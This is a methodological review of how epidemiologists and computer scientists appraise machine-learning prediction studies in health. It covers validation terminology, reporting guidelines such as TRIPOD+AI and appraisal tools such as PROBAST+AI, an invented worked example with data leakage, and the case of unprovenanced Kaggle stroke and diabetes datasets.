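# Reviewing machine-learning studies in health: reporting standards and the epidemiological critique

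## What a health prediction study is, and how two fields judge it

A health prediction study uses the records of people whose outcome the researchers already know to build a prediction model, which is a formula or algorithm that estimates how likely another person is to have, or to develop, the same outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is present now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as a stroke or death. Doctors and patients can use the estimate when deciding on further tests, treatment or discharge from hospital. Researchers produce a great many of these models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an appraisal tool for such studies, cites 381 prognostic models for covid-19 from the first 15 months of the pandemic and adds that reviews have found most published models to be of poor quality.

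Health prediction studies predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. In 1998 researchers used seven carefully chosen predictors from 5,345 people to build the Framingham Risk Score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary heart disease. Serghiou and Rough (2022), in *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists*, a primer on neural networks, count it as an early application of machine learning in medicine. Machine learning methods use a computer to estimate from data how the predictors relate to the outcome. The term usually refers to more flexible methods than the one used for the Framingham score, but the logic of the study is the same.

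Finding a risk factor is different from predicting. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* that a larger sample makes a difference between two groups' averages more statistically significant, but the groups overlap as much as before, so it is no easier to tell which group a new patient belongs to. Papers often confuse association with prediction. In a review of diabetes research that Cao and colleagues tabulate, 61% of the studies labelled as prediction had only shown an association.

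Two research communities now build and review prediction studies. Epidemiologists, who study health and disease in populations, and medical statisticians form one, and computer scientists form the other. Each community has its own habits. These overlap more than you would expect from the arguments between the fields, but a paper that satisfies a reviewer from one field can fail to answer most of the questions a reviewer from the other would ask.

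### From patient records to a performance figure

The researchers first decide whose records to include, which predictors the model can use, and what counts as the outcome. They then fit the model on a training set. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent image and language systems, computes weighted sums of the predictors, passes them through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce a probability. The weights start out random. A loss function measures how far the predictions for people in the training set are from what happened to them, and the fitting procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss.

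Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, also fits weights to data, but it usually has only a handful of them. In the handbook chapter *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) calculate that a small network with ten predictors and two hidden layers of 100 units each has 11,301 adjustable numbers. A model with that many can fit chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones, which is called overfitting. Its performance on the training data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will predict outcomes for new patients. In the extreme case, a decision tree that keeps splitting patients into subgroups until each holds one person predicts its training data perfectly but may be useless for anyone else.

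The fitting procedure leaves some settings open, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on a separate tuning set. Because they chose the model for its score on the tuning set, that score also overstates how well the model performs. They therefore need a third portion of the data, the test set, which Serghiou and Rough say researchers should use "only once", after they have settled on the final model.

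One of their examples shows the whole sequence. Avati and colleagues used the electronic health records of 221,284 patients, with 13,654 predictors, to predict death from any cause within a year. They divided the data 8:1:1 into training, tuning and test sets and fitted a network with 18 layers of 512 units. They had decided in advance to tolerate one false alarm in ten, and at that level the network identified one in three deaths.

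What does a figure like that estimate? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of how machine learning tests its models, write the measured error of a model *f* on *n* test cases as

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *x* stands for a person's predictors, *y* for the outcome, and ℓ for the penalty when the prediction misses. Readers care about a different quantity, the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$: the average penalty over everybody the test cases stand for. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together justify the step from one to the other. The test data must be independent of the model. The test cases must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them. (Weaker versions sometimes suffice, at the price of a wider margin of error.) A good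 deal of reviewing comes down to checking these conditions, and then asking which people the "distribution" consists of.

### An invented manuscript

In this invented manuscript, researchers trained a neural network to predict death within 30 days of hospital admission. Their data cover 5,000 admissions at one hospital and include 200 deaths. The admissions came from 4,000 patients, 1,000 of whom were admitted twice. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the admissions to training and 20% to testing, so the test set had 1,000 admissions and 40 deaths. They report an AUROC of 0.91 without a confidence interval.

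AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. Of the test admissions, 40 ended in death and 960 did not, which gives 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs with one of each. An AUROC of 0.91 means that the network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in about 34,900 of those pairs. Guessing would get half of the pairs right and score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

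A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong risks. Halving every probability the network produces would leave its AUROC at 0.91, because the order of patients would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 20% would get a prediction of 10%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It matters whenever a doctor acts on the predicted risk itself, for instance by moving everyone above 15% to closer monitoring.

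The authors got the 0.91 from internal validation, measuring performance by splitting the data set they used to develop the model. Resampling that data set, for example by cross-validation, also counts as internal validation. External validation uses participants whose data were not used in development or internal validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* separates two common forms of it, temporal validation on later patients at the same place and geographic validation on patients somewhere else. Internal validation can expose overfitting, but it cannot show whether the model would work in other patients, because the authors have not sampled that population.

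A study has to name that population before anyone can check it. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) distinguishes generalisability, which is success in a wider population that includes the original one, from transportability, which is success in a separate population. Its example is a cardiovascular disease model developed on adults admitted to hospitals in Manchester. Applying the model to adults admitted to any British hospital is a matter of generalisability, while applying it to people who visit their family doctor is a matter of transportability.

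Reviewers also judge a study's risk of bias and its applicability. Risk of bias is the chance that the design or analysis makes the performance estimate systematically wrong. Moons and colleagues stress that the error can run in either direction, so a study can also make a model look worse than it is. Applicability is whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use the reader has in mind. The invented study could have a low risk of bias and still be of little use to a doctor at a children's hospital if the 4,000 patients were all adults.

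### One word, two meanings

*What Is Machine Learning?* (Bi, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier primer for epidemiologists, named language as a barrier to reading machine-learning studies. Most of the differences in terminology cause no trouble once the terms are translated. Most entries in the table come from Serghiou and Rough's table, and the rows on validation and test sets follow Moons and colleagues.

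| Computer science | Epidemiology and medical statistics | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Predictor, covariate, independent variable | A piece of information the model uses |
| Label, target | Outcome, response variable | What the model predicts |
| Noisy labels | Outcome with measurement error | Some recorded outcomes are wrong |
| Weights | Coefficients | The numbers that fitting adjusts |
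| Bias term | Intercept | A constant in the model, unrelated to risk of bias |
| Training set | Derivation or development set | Data for fitting the model |
| Validation set | Tuning set | Data for choosing the model's settings |
| Test set | Validation set | Data for measuring the final model |
| Recall | Sensitivity | Share of people with the outcome whom the model flags |
| Precision | Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the outcome |

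The term "validation" causes confusion because the two fields use it for different steps. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for diagnosis from medical images. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 118 of them, testing alone in 74, and both in nine. One study set aside 45 cases for "validation" and another 95 for an independent test. Another picked its best model on a "tuning set" and measured it on a "validation set". The type of journal does not help much in telling which meaning applies, since the term meant tuning alone in about 59% of the papers in medical journals and 58% of those in other journals.

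Suppose the invented manuscript had reported that its network "reached an AUROC of 0.91 in validation". A computer scientist might take this for the tuning score and look for the test result. A medical reader might assume that the finished model had been tried on other patients, perhaps at another hospital. Both would be wrong, since the figure comes from a random fifth of one hospital's admissions. The medical reader's mistake is more serious, because performance tends to be lower on outside data than on tuning data, often by a lot. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often readers misread the term, so the harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

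Studies sometimes call a validation external when it is not. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, appraised 80 studies of machine learning against antibiotic resistance. Seven used the words "external validation" or "independent" for a random split of a single data set. One of the seven split 2,683 bacterial samples from one hospital 80 to 20 and called the smaller part an independent data set for external validation. The invented manuscript has the same design. In an eighth study, the researchers claimed to have validated their approach across four species, but they used a split of one laboratory's data. The count is slightly uncertain, because two separate readings of the same papers flagged eleven and nine misdescribed designs before the team settled on eight. The team also favoured studies that showed signs of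 external validation when it chose the 80, so the wider literature may well be worse.

Researchers have not agreed on how to resolve the inconsistent use of "validation". Kim and colleagues think that trying to impose one usage would probably be futile, and ask authors to define the word early in the paper. Moons and colleagues apply "validation data" to any data used to evaluate a model. Cao and colleagues want authors to name the exact procedure every time, such as "5-fold cross-validation". Their rule is the most useful of the three for a reviewer, who can also use it to ask the authors which patients they set aside, how they did so, and what they had already decided when they looked at those patients' data.

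### Why the fields ask different things

Machine learning's way of testing models came out of a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of early artificial intelligence research, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of that kind, and the American defence research agency DARPA, which was paying for much of the work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors all get the same concrete problem and public training data, and are ranked by their scores on data they have not seen.

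A modern benchmark still has a prediction problem, a standard data set with its split, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The classic example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Researchers tested new methods on it for years, until accuracy reached about 99.87% and the problem was no longer interesting. Researchers are expected to justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this expectation the "iron rule" of the field.

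To compare methods, researchers need to test them on the same data set, and it matters much less whose handwriting the data set contains. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) credits the speed of recent progress in machine learning to shared data, shared code and open competitions, which let one group build on another's work very easily. Medical research has trouble matching this because patient records are hard to share.

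Computer scientists also take care over testing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If researchers check many models against the test set and keep the best, that model's test error will understate its true error, sometimes substantially. In the invented manuscript, 1,000 patients appear in the data twice, so the test cases may not be independent of the model or of each other, which could break computer science's own rules.

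Epidemiologists and medical statisticians start from the quantity they want to estimate, which they call the estimand. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) defines the estimand of a conventional validation study as a given performance measure of the model in the validation population. This definition specifies a population but not a comparison with other models. The usual questions follow from it, namely who belongs to this population, how these patients came to be in the data, and how far the estimate could be off by chance.

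*Machine learning in mental health and its relationship with epidemiological practice* (DelPozo-Banos, Stewart and John, 2024) describes the core principles of the two fields as "at odds" because epidemiologists want to understand how exposures lead to outcomes, while machine-learning researchers want maximum accuracy. For example, both use logistic regression, but epidemiologists study the coefficients and worry about predictors that are correlated with each other, while machine-learning researchers mostly ignore the coefficients and look at how well the model predicts. This description is fair for the epidemiology of causes but fits clinical prediction less well, since the people who built the Framingham score also wanted to predict risk accurately. In prediction studies, both fields mostly share the goal of accuracy but differ over which people the predictions should be accurate for.

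The antibiotic-resistance appraisal by Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues offers a small test of how much this difference in researchers' training shows in published work. About half of the regression studies they read had assessed calibration, but none of the 18 deep-learning studies had. They consider two explanations. Deep learning may have taken its conventions from computer vision, where studies are expected to show only good discrimination on held-out data, or calibration may be harder to define for some of the tasks, such as identifying a species from a spectrum. Their sample is too small to decide between the two. Both groups often lacked external validation, which 48% of the regression studies and 44% of the deep-learning studies had done.

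### Advice written for both sides

Serghiou and Rough wrote their primer because few epidemiologists had any formal training in deep learning. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 2023. They aim to help readers engage with medical applications of deep learning, evaluate them critically, and talk more easily to computer scientists. According to the abstract of the published version, they don't cover practical instructions for training models or causal questions. The primer is an introduction with some advice on evaluation near the end, rather than a reviewing checklist.

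Google funded the work and employed both authors when they first drafted it, so the more enthusiastic passages should be read with some caution. The funding seems less likely to have influenced the advice on evaluation, which sets a higher standard than many developers meet. The authors advise developers to use the test set only once and to report several performance measures, with confidence intervals and a clinically meaningful interpretation. They add that standard machine-learning measures do not, on their own, show benefit or harm to patients. By comparison, about a third of the imaging papers that Kim and colleagues read had no held-out test data.

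A medical statistician would want something different in two places. The primer presents the three-way split as the normal procedure. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review of methods papers, reports that the literature discourages data splitting and often recommends cross-validation or bootstrapping (drawing repeated samples from the same data). Much of this disagreement is probably about dataset size. Avati and colleagues could set aside a tenth of their patients and still test on some 22,000 people, but setting aside a fifth of the admissions in the invented manuscript provides only 40 deaths to test on.

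The two fields also differ on how to handle the loss of performance in new populations. Serghiou and Rough discuss it among the practical challenges of real-world use and offer monitoring and regular retraining as remedies. Those are sensible engineering practices for a system that is already running, but an epidemiologist would want evidence from the new population before anyone uses the system there.

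Quistberg, Mooney and colleagues (2024) replied in the same journal with *Invited commentary*, printed in 2025. They ask that a deep-learning paper describe the training data, the model and its parameters, how the researchers trained and adjusted it, how it performed, and the ethical aspects. They give the training data the most attention because much of a model's bias may start there, and they want readers to learn how the researchers sampled the data and how reliable the measurements are. They also want epidemiologists to adopt computer science's habit of sharing models and data where they can. Overall, they hold that the old principles of study design, bias and interpretation still apply to the new methods.

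They give an example of how selection bias, an old problem, can take a new form. A language model that extracts diagnoses from clinical notes might work better at hospitals with a particular record system. If researchers use it to identify patients with a disease but find the comparison group some other way, they introduce this bias before the analysis begins.

More recent statements from epidemiologists are often more about using machine learning than judging it. *What Epidemiologists Can Do in the Era of Machine Learning* (Nishi and Inoue, 2025) lists seven ways for the field to engage with artificial intelligence. Most are opportunities, such as using images and text to measure things that nobody could quantify before. One is a reviewer's task, which is to watch for models that work worse for some groups of people. The paper cites models trained on public collections of chest X-rays that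 wrongly reported "no finding" for female, Black and Hispanic patients. A model can have an excellent overall AUROC and still work worse for some groups.

None of these authors would accept the invented manuscript as it stands. Serghiou and Rough would want it to include an interval, more than one measure, and an explanation of what 0.91 means to a doctor on the ward. Quistberg and colleagues would ask who the 4,000 patients were, and Nishi and Inoue would ask whether the network ranks some of them less accurately than others.

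## The reporting guidelines and appraisal tools

Reviewers can use two kinds of document to check a prediction study systematically. A reporting guideline lists what authors must disclose, and an appraisal tool is a set of questions for judging how well they did the work. For clinical prediction models, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current reporting guideline. Moons and colleagues published the matching appraisal tool, PROBAST+AI, in 2025. Five people helped to run both projects, which share a protocol.

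A study can meet every item of TRIPOD+AI and still have a badly biased result. Suppose the researchers rewrite the invented manuscript to do so. They now disclose the repeat admissions and explain that they divided admissions, not patients, between training and testing. They also add a confidence interval and share their code. But some patients still have one admission in the training set and another in the test set, so the AUROC of 0.91 may be just as inflated as before. An assessor using PROBAST+AI would, however, now have the evidence to answer "no" when asked whether the researchers avoided data leakage.

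Conversely, careful researchers might keep each patient's admissions together but forget to report it. The assessor would then have to answer "no information", because the appraisal is limited by what the paper reports.

People fairly often confuse reporting guidelines with appraisal tools. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a systematic review, criticizes CLAIM, a reporting guideline for medical imaging, for lacking a risk-of-bias scoring system and calls for one to be added. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* wrongly classes PROBAST+AI, an appraisal tool, as a reporting guideline. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". It also does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

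### What TRIPOD+AI makes authors disclose

TRIPOD+AI has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. Forty parts apply to every prediction study, eight only to studies that develop a model, and four only to studies that evaluate one. The invented manuscript does both, so all 52 parts apply to it.

Many of the items concern the patients and the data. Authors report where the data came from and why they chose that source, the dates, the number and location of the centres, the eligibility criteria, and the treatments patients received. They define the outcome and its time horizon, and every predictor, including how and when it was measured. If someone had to interpret images or notes to determine the outcome, the authors describe that person's qualifications.

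The items on analysis require authors to justify the size of the study, explain how they handled missing data, and describe how they divided the data. Authors must also describe every step in building the model, including tuning, and name all the performance measures they used. The results must include the number of participants and outcome events for each analysis, and performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The invented manuscript fails this last requirement because it reports 0.91 without a confidence interval.

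Authors who fit a logistic regression can print the equation so that anyone can calculate a patient's risk, but a neural network has no short equation. Collins and colleagues note that with some machine-learning models even the predictors remain unclear. They therefore ask authors to supply the formula, the code or another way to get predictions for new patients, along with any restrictions on access. Authors must also explain what a user should do when a predictor is missing or of poor quality, and how much expertise the user needs.

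Authors can satisfy some items by stating that they had no protocol, did not register the study or did not involve patients. This makes sense in a reporting guideline because the statement informs readers, but it means that a completed checklist does not show that a study followed good practice.

A separate list of 13 items covers the abstract, the only part many readers will see. The items include the data source, the setting, the outcome, the number of participants and events, and performance with confidence intervals. In the invented manuscript, the abstract would have to report the 200 deaths as well as the 0.91.

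TRIPOD+AI replaces a 2015 version that focused mainly on regression. The most visible additions cover fairness (whether a model disadvantages particular groups of people) and open science. The checklist is primarily for models that do not generate text or images, because its developers had not considered systems such as ChatGPT when writing it.

### How PROBAST+AI reaches a judgement

An assessor using PROBAST+AI works through four steps. The first is to define the purpose of the assessment by recording the population, the model, any comparator, the outcome, the timing, the setting and the intended use, which the assessor needs in order to judge applicability. The second is to classify the study as development, evaluation or both. For evaluation, the assessor also notes whether the performance estimates come from the training data itself (apparent performance), internal validation or external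 validation. A paper that adds a predictor to an existing model counts as development.

Most of the work is in the third step, where the assessor answers up to 34 signalling questions in four domains and rates each domain.

| Domain | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation | Main matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 3 | 3 | Data source, study design, inclusions and exclusions |
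| Predictors | 4 | 4 | Consistent measurement, blinding to the outcome, availability at the time of use |
| Outcome | 4 | 4 | Definition, consistent assessment, blinding to the predictors, timing |
| Analysis | 5 | 7 | Sample size, missing data, class imbalance, overfitting, leakage, performance measures |
| Total | 16 | 18 | |

The 11 questions in the first three domains are the same for development and evaluation. If the researchers built and tested the model on one data set, as in the invented manuscript, the assessor can use the same answers for both. If the test data came from another hospital, the answers may not be the same, because that hospital may have measured the predictors or the outcome differently.

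The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and, for some questions, not applicable. Moons and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" is the favourable answer. A "no" indicates a possible problem but does not automatically mean a high rating for the domain. The assessor weighs the answers and rates the domain as low, high or unclear. This rating is for concern about quality in the development half and for risk of bias in the evaluation half. The assessor also rates the first three domains separately for applicability.

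In the fourth step the assessor combines the domain ratings into overall judgements, again with some discretion. A model without external validation might get a high risk of bias for its analysis, but Moons and colleagues allow the assessor to change the overall rating to low if the researchers developed the model on a large data set, used some form of internal validation, and did well in the other three domains. The invented manuscript would have trouble qualifying because it has only 200 deaths and its internal validation has the leak.

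Assessors don't add up points at any stage. This is probably wise, since one serious flaw can matter more than several small ones, but it also means that two careful assessors can give the same answers and reach different ratings.

### Why quality and risk of bias are separate

The original PROBAST, from 2019, had 20 signalling questions and assessed risk of bias for both development and evaluation. The new version assesses risk of bias only for evaluation, and assesses the quality of the process for development. This is because an evaluation study estimates the model's performance, which can be biased, while building a model does not in itself produce such an estimate. Moons and colleagues compare building a model to manufacturing a drug or medical device, which happens once, while testing can happen many times.

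Separating the two ratings helps when they disagree. The network in the invented manuscript learned from only 160 deaths, because the other 40 went into the test set, so an assessor could reasonably have high concern about its quality. Suppose a second hospital then tests the network carefully on many of its own patients and finds that it ranks them badly. The performance estimate from that test would have a low risk of bias, even though the model is poor. If a well-built model is tested carelessly, readers should distrust the performance estimate but not necessarily the model.

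Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision. A test set with 40 deaths gives a wide confidence interval, so the estimate could be too high or too low by chance, even without systematic error. But they include a question about sample size among those on risk of bias in evaluation, which blurs the distinction somewhat. A reviewer can keep the two apart by noting the width of the interval separately.

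### What expert consensus can establish

Both documents were developed through Delphi surveys, in which experts rate proposed items anonymously, see the combined ratings, and rate again. The PROBAST+AI team began in October 2020 by surveying more than 50 researchers who had used the 2019 tool in a large review of covid-19 models. The team drew up 26 candidate questions from their suggestions. Three survey rounds followed between 2021 and 2023, with 95 responses from 201 invitations, then 144 from 294, then 131 from 299. A question was included only if at least 80% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it. If a question fell short but seemed essential, the team could reword it and put it to another vote.

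Twenty-six people attended a final meeting in October 2023. They discussed and voted on only ten questions, all new or reworded since the last round, because many of the others already had strong support.

The TRIPOD+AI team started with 65 candidate items and set a 70% threshold. One item, on involving patients and the public in the research, reached 69% in the second round. The steering group kept it for discussion anyway, and it is now item 19. That seems sensible, but it also shows that the thresholds are conventions and that the organisers' judgement matters.

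A Delphi survey can establish that informed people from different backgrounds think a question is worth asking. That is useful for these two documents because the two fields tend to review so differently. In the first TRIPOD+AI round, 70 respondents worked in statistics or data science, 69 in artificial intelligence or machine learning, 50 in clinical fields and 40 in epidemiology (they could choose more than one). The result would be hard to dismiss as only statisticians' preferences.

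Finding out whether studies that fail an item report inflated performance requires comparing them with studies that pass, or simulating the error and measuring its effect. Expert agreement alone does not establish this. Some items hardly need a vote, such as whether a study tested its model on anything besides the training data. A vote settles less on other items. For example, the experts agreed that a sample size should be "reasonable" but did not give a number.

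Fewer than half of the people invited to each PROBAST+AI round responded. The organisers invited people who had written relevant papers and found others through social media and participants' recommendations. These methods tend to bring in people who already care about reporting and appraisal standards. For TRIPOD+AI, 123 of the 200 respondents in the second round were in Europe and one was in Africa. But both teams also drew on systematic reviews of flaws in published studies, as well as on respondents' opinions.

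### Matching the guideline to the study

Other kinds of study have their own reporting guidelines, several of which extend older lists. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD 2015, the list for studies that compare a test's results with an accepted way of establishing the diagnosis. More than 240 people took part in the Delphi process. The 18 new or modified items cover the handling of data sets, the AI test and its evaluation, and algorithmic bias and fairness. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, names QUADAS-AI as the corresponding tool for judging risk of bias.

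Clinical trials test whether patients do better when doctors use an AI system. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera and colleagues) presents SPIRIT-AI, which covers the protocol a team writes before the trial. Its companion, CONSORT-AI, covers the report of the completed trial. Both include items on the algorithm's version, how people and the system interact, and error analysis.

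SPIRIT and CONSORT, the parent guidelines of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, were revised in 2025. *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* describes the revisions, which include new, revised and merged items and a section on open science. The AI items predate these revisions, so researchers planning or reporting a new trial should start from the relevant 2025 guideline and check how the AI items fit.

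DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies of a system in live clinical use, which come between laboratory testing and a full trial. Studies of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have their own guidelines. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes a living document, so authors should look up the latest version before using it. CHART is narrower and covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

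| Type of study | Guideline | Version and size |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or evaluating a prediction model | TRIPOD+AI | 2024; 27 items; replaces TRIPOD 2015 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | STARD-AI | 2025; STARD 2015 with 18 new or modified items |
| Protocol for a clinical trial | SPIRIT-AI | 2020; 15 AI items; parent revised in 2025 |
| Report of a clinical trial | CONSORT-AI | 2020; 14 AI items; parent revised in 2025 |
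| Early clinical use | DECIDE-AI | 2022; 17 AI-specific and 10 generic items |
| Medical imaging | CLAIM | 2024 update; 44 items |
| Large language models | TRIPOD-LLM | 2025; living document |
| Chatbots giving health advice | CHART | 2025 |

A study can belong in several rows. A network that reads chest X-rays and estimates the probability of pneumonia is a prediction model, a diagnostic test and an imaging system. The invented manuscript is easier to place because it predicts an outcome from hospital records and has no trial or images, so TRIPOD+AI is the guideline to use.

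### A checklist for both fields

All the guidelines in the table come from medicine, whereas *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is meant for any science that uses machine learning. Its 19 authors came from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. They built on TRIPOD, CLAIM and a checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and agreed on 32 items in eight modules. They reached consensus among themselves, without the outside surveys used for TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI.

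Kapoor and colleagues limit the checklist to "ML-based science", meaning research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They exclude work on improving machine-learning methods and the routine use of prediction inside an organisation, where people mostly need to know which of several models works best and can soon see whether its predictions come true. The checklist would therefore not cover a hospital choosing between two alert systems for its own wards. It applies to the invented manuscript once its authors claim that hospital records can predict death within 30 days.

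The first item is the population or distribution that the claim is about. Later items cover the larger set from which the researchers sampled their data and why it represents that population. These items would be familiar to an epidemiologist. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the conference checklist had no such question, because research on methods often aims for a better score on a benchmark. Other items would be more familiar to a computer scientist, such as the exact version of the code, the computing equipment, and a script that reproduces every result. The checklist also has a module on data leakage.

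REFORMS is a reporting standard, but its guidance also explains what counts as an adequate answer to each item, which brings it closer to appraisal than a bare list. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately took no side where experts still disagree about methods. REFORMS seems well designed as a bridge between the fields, but they intend it to supplement each field's existing requirements, and it does not replace TRIPOD+AI for a clinical prediction model.

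### Too many guidelines?

Such additions have led to complaints. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of methodological rigor and limited coverage of generative artificial intelligence*, found 68 reporting guidelines for medical artificial intelligence published by the end of 2024, with significant overlap, particularly in imaging, which accounted for about a fifth of the total. Only 39.7% of the guidelines described how they were developed, so readers cannot tell whether the rest came from a proper consensus process.

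In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) searched up to February 2026 using different criteria and counted 46 frameworks. They call the field "rapidly expanding but fragmented". The difference between 68 and 46 suggests how hard it is to decide which frameworks to count.

Attempts to consolidate guidelines can add to their number. Chew and Ngiam (2026), in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, warn that the growing number of guidelines could cause confusion and inefficiency, and then combine 30 existing frameworks into a new one. El Emam, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*, describe how two of them merged earlier checklists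 into a single list, which JMIR Publications journals then adopted. Their editorial came out about two weeks after TRIPOD+AI, so researchers reporting a prediction model had two consolidated lists to choose from. CREMLS covers only models that use structured data and have not yet influenced care.

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI replace older lists instead of adding to them. The plus sign means that each document covers both regression and machine learning. Collins and colleagues tell authors to stop using the 2015 checklist, and Moons and colleagues say that their tool supersedes the 2019 version. Both groups regard a strict division between statistical and machine-learning models as a false dichotomy, which separate lists would reinforce. Kapoor and colleagues instead defend adding a checklist. They accept that another one might seem a burden but argue that errors keep recurring across fields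 and will probably get worse without systematic intervention.

The harmonisers have the stronger argument for prediction models, where authors now have one obvious reporting guideline and reviewers have one obvious appraisal tool. Their approach has done less to simplify the wider set of guidelines. TRIPOD alone has further versions for clustered data, systematic reviews, protocols and language models. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) devoted a whole article, *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, to which guideline to use and when.

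Journals could reduce the confusion by requiring a particular guideline for each kind of study. *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found that many high-impact medical journals did not require any guideline. JMIR Publications recommends CREMLS but does not require it, because its editors first want to see the benefits and the burden on authors.

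## Where the data came from, who was included and when the prediction is made

Most items in TRIPOD+AI make sense only if the data describe real patients, and reviewers can no longer assume that. The provenance of a data set is the record of who collected it, where, when and why, and of any changes made since. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 published studies of prediction models that relied on two data sets with no such record.

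### Two data sets without a source

Both data sets, one for predicting stroke and the other for predicting diabetes, come from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data and compete to build the best model. Each is a table in which every row supposedly describes a patient. Gibson came across Kaggle while looking for data for his doctorate, and could not find out where the tables originally came from.

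Gibson's team checked the documentation against nine items from TRIPOD+AI. The documentation contained nothing on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and QUT (2026), the Australian university where he works, gives the score as 0 out of 9.

The team also looked at the values themselves. Retraction Watch's May 2026 news report, *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, describes thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Code & Cure's podcast episode about the study, *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, reports that the diabetes table covers 100,000 people, yet blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) take only 18 different values. The two should rise and fall together, but in this table they are only weakly related.

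Someone might have produced these patterns by rounding real measurements and deleting incomplete records, so they don't prove that anyone invented the patients. Gibson and colleagues could not verify the authenticity of either data set. A reviewer doesn't need proof of fabrication, because if nobody knows whom the rows describe, a performance figure from them is not an estimate for any population.

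The 125 studies were often less cautious. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models were in clinical use, and a medical device patent cites another. Eleven more had become computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online in July 2026. It is unclear how many patients any of these models affected.

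Several papers named a source for the same stroke data, but the sources conflict. Retraction Watch lists clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and electronic records from McKinsey, the consulting firm.

The models also appear in 86 review articles, where the problem is harder to see. The systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* includes ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. If several of the ten used the same table, their results do not independently confirm one another.

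Journals have started to retract the papers, and QUT counted seven retractions by 10 July 2026, about 6% of the 125. Some authors have defended the data by pointing out how widely it is used. One answered criticism by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data set, and *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April. In a new preprint in July, researchers justified their choice by noting that more than 100 articles had used the data. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* points out that they took that figure from the research that had warned against using the data.

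Kaggle removed a different data set, a collection of photographs supposedly showing people who had had a stroke. Many showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with another cause, and some showed film stars. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, had told Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle took it down only after a dental journal complained that it included the journal's copyrighted pictures. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on the images, but the stroke table was still online in July.

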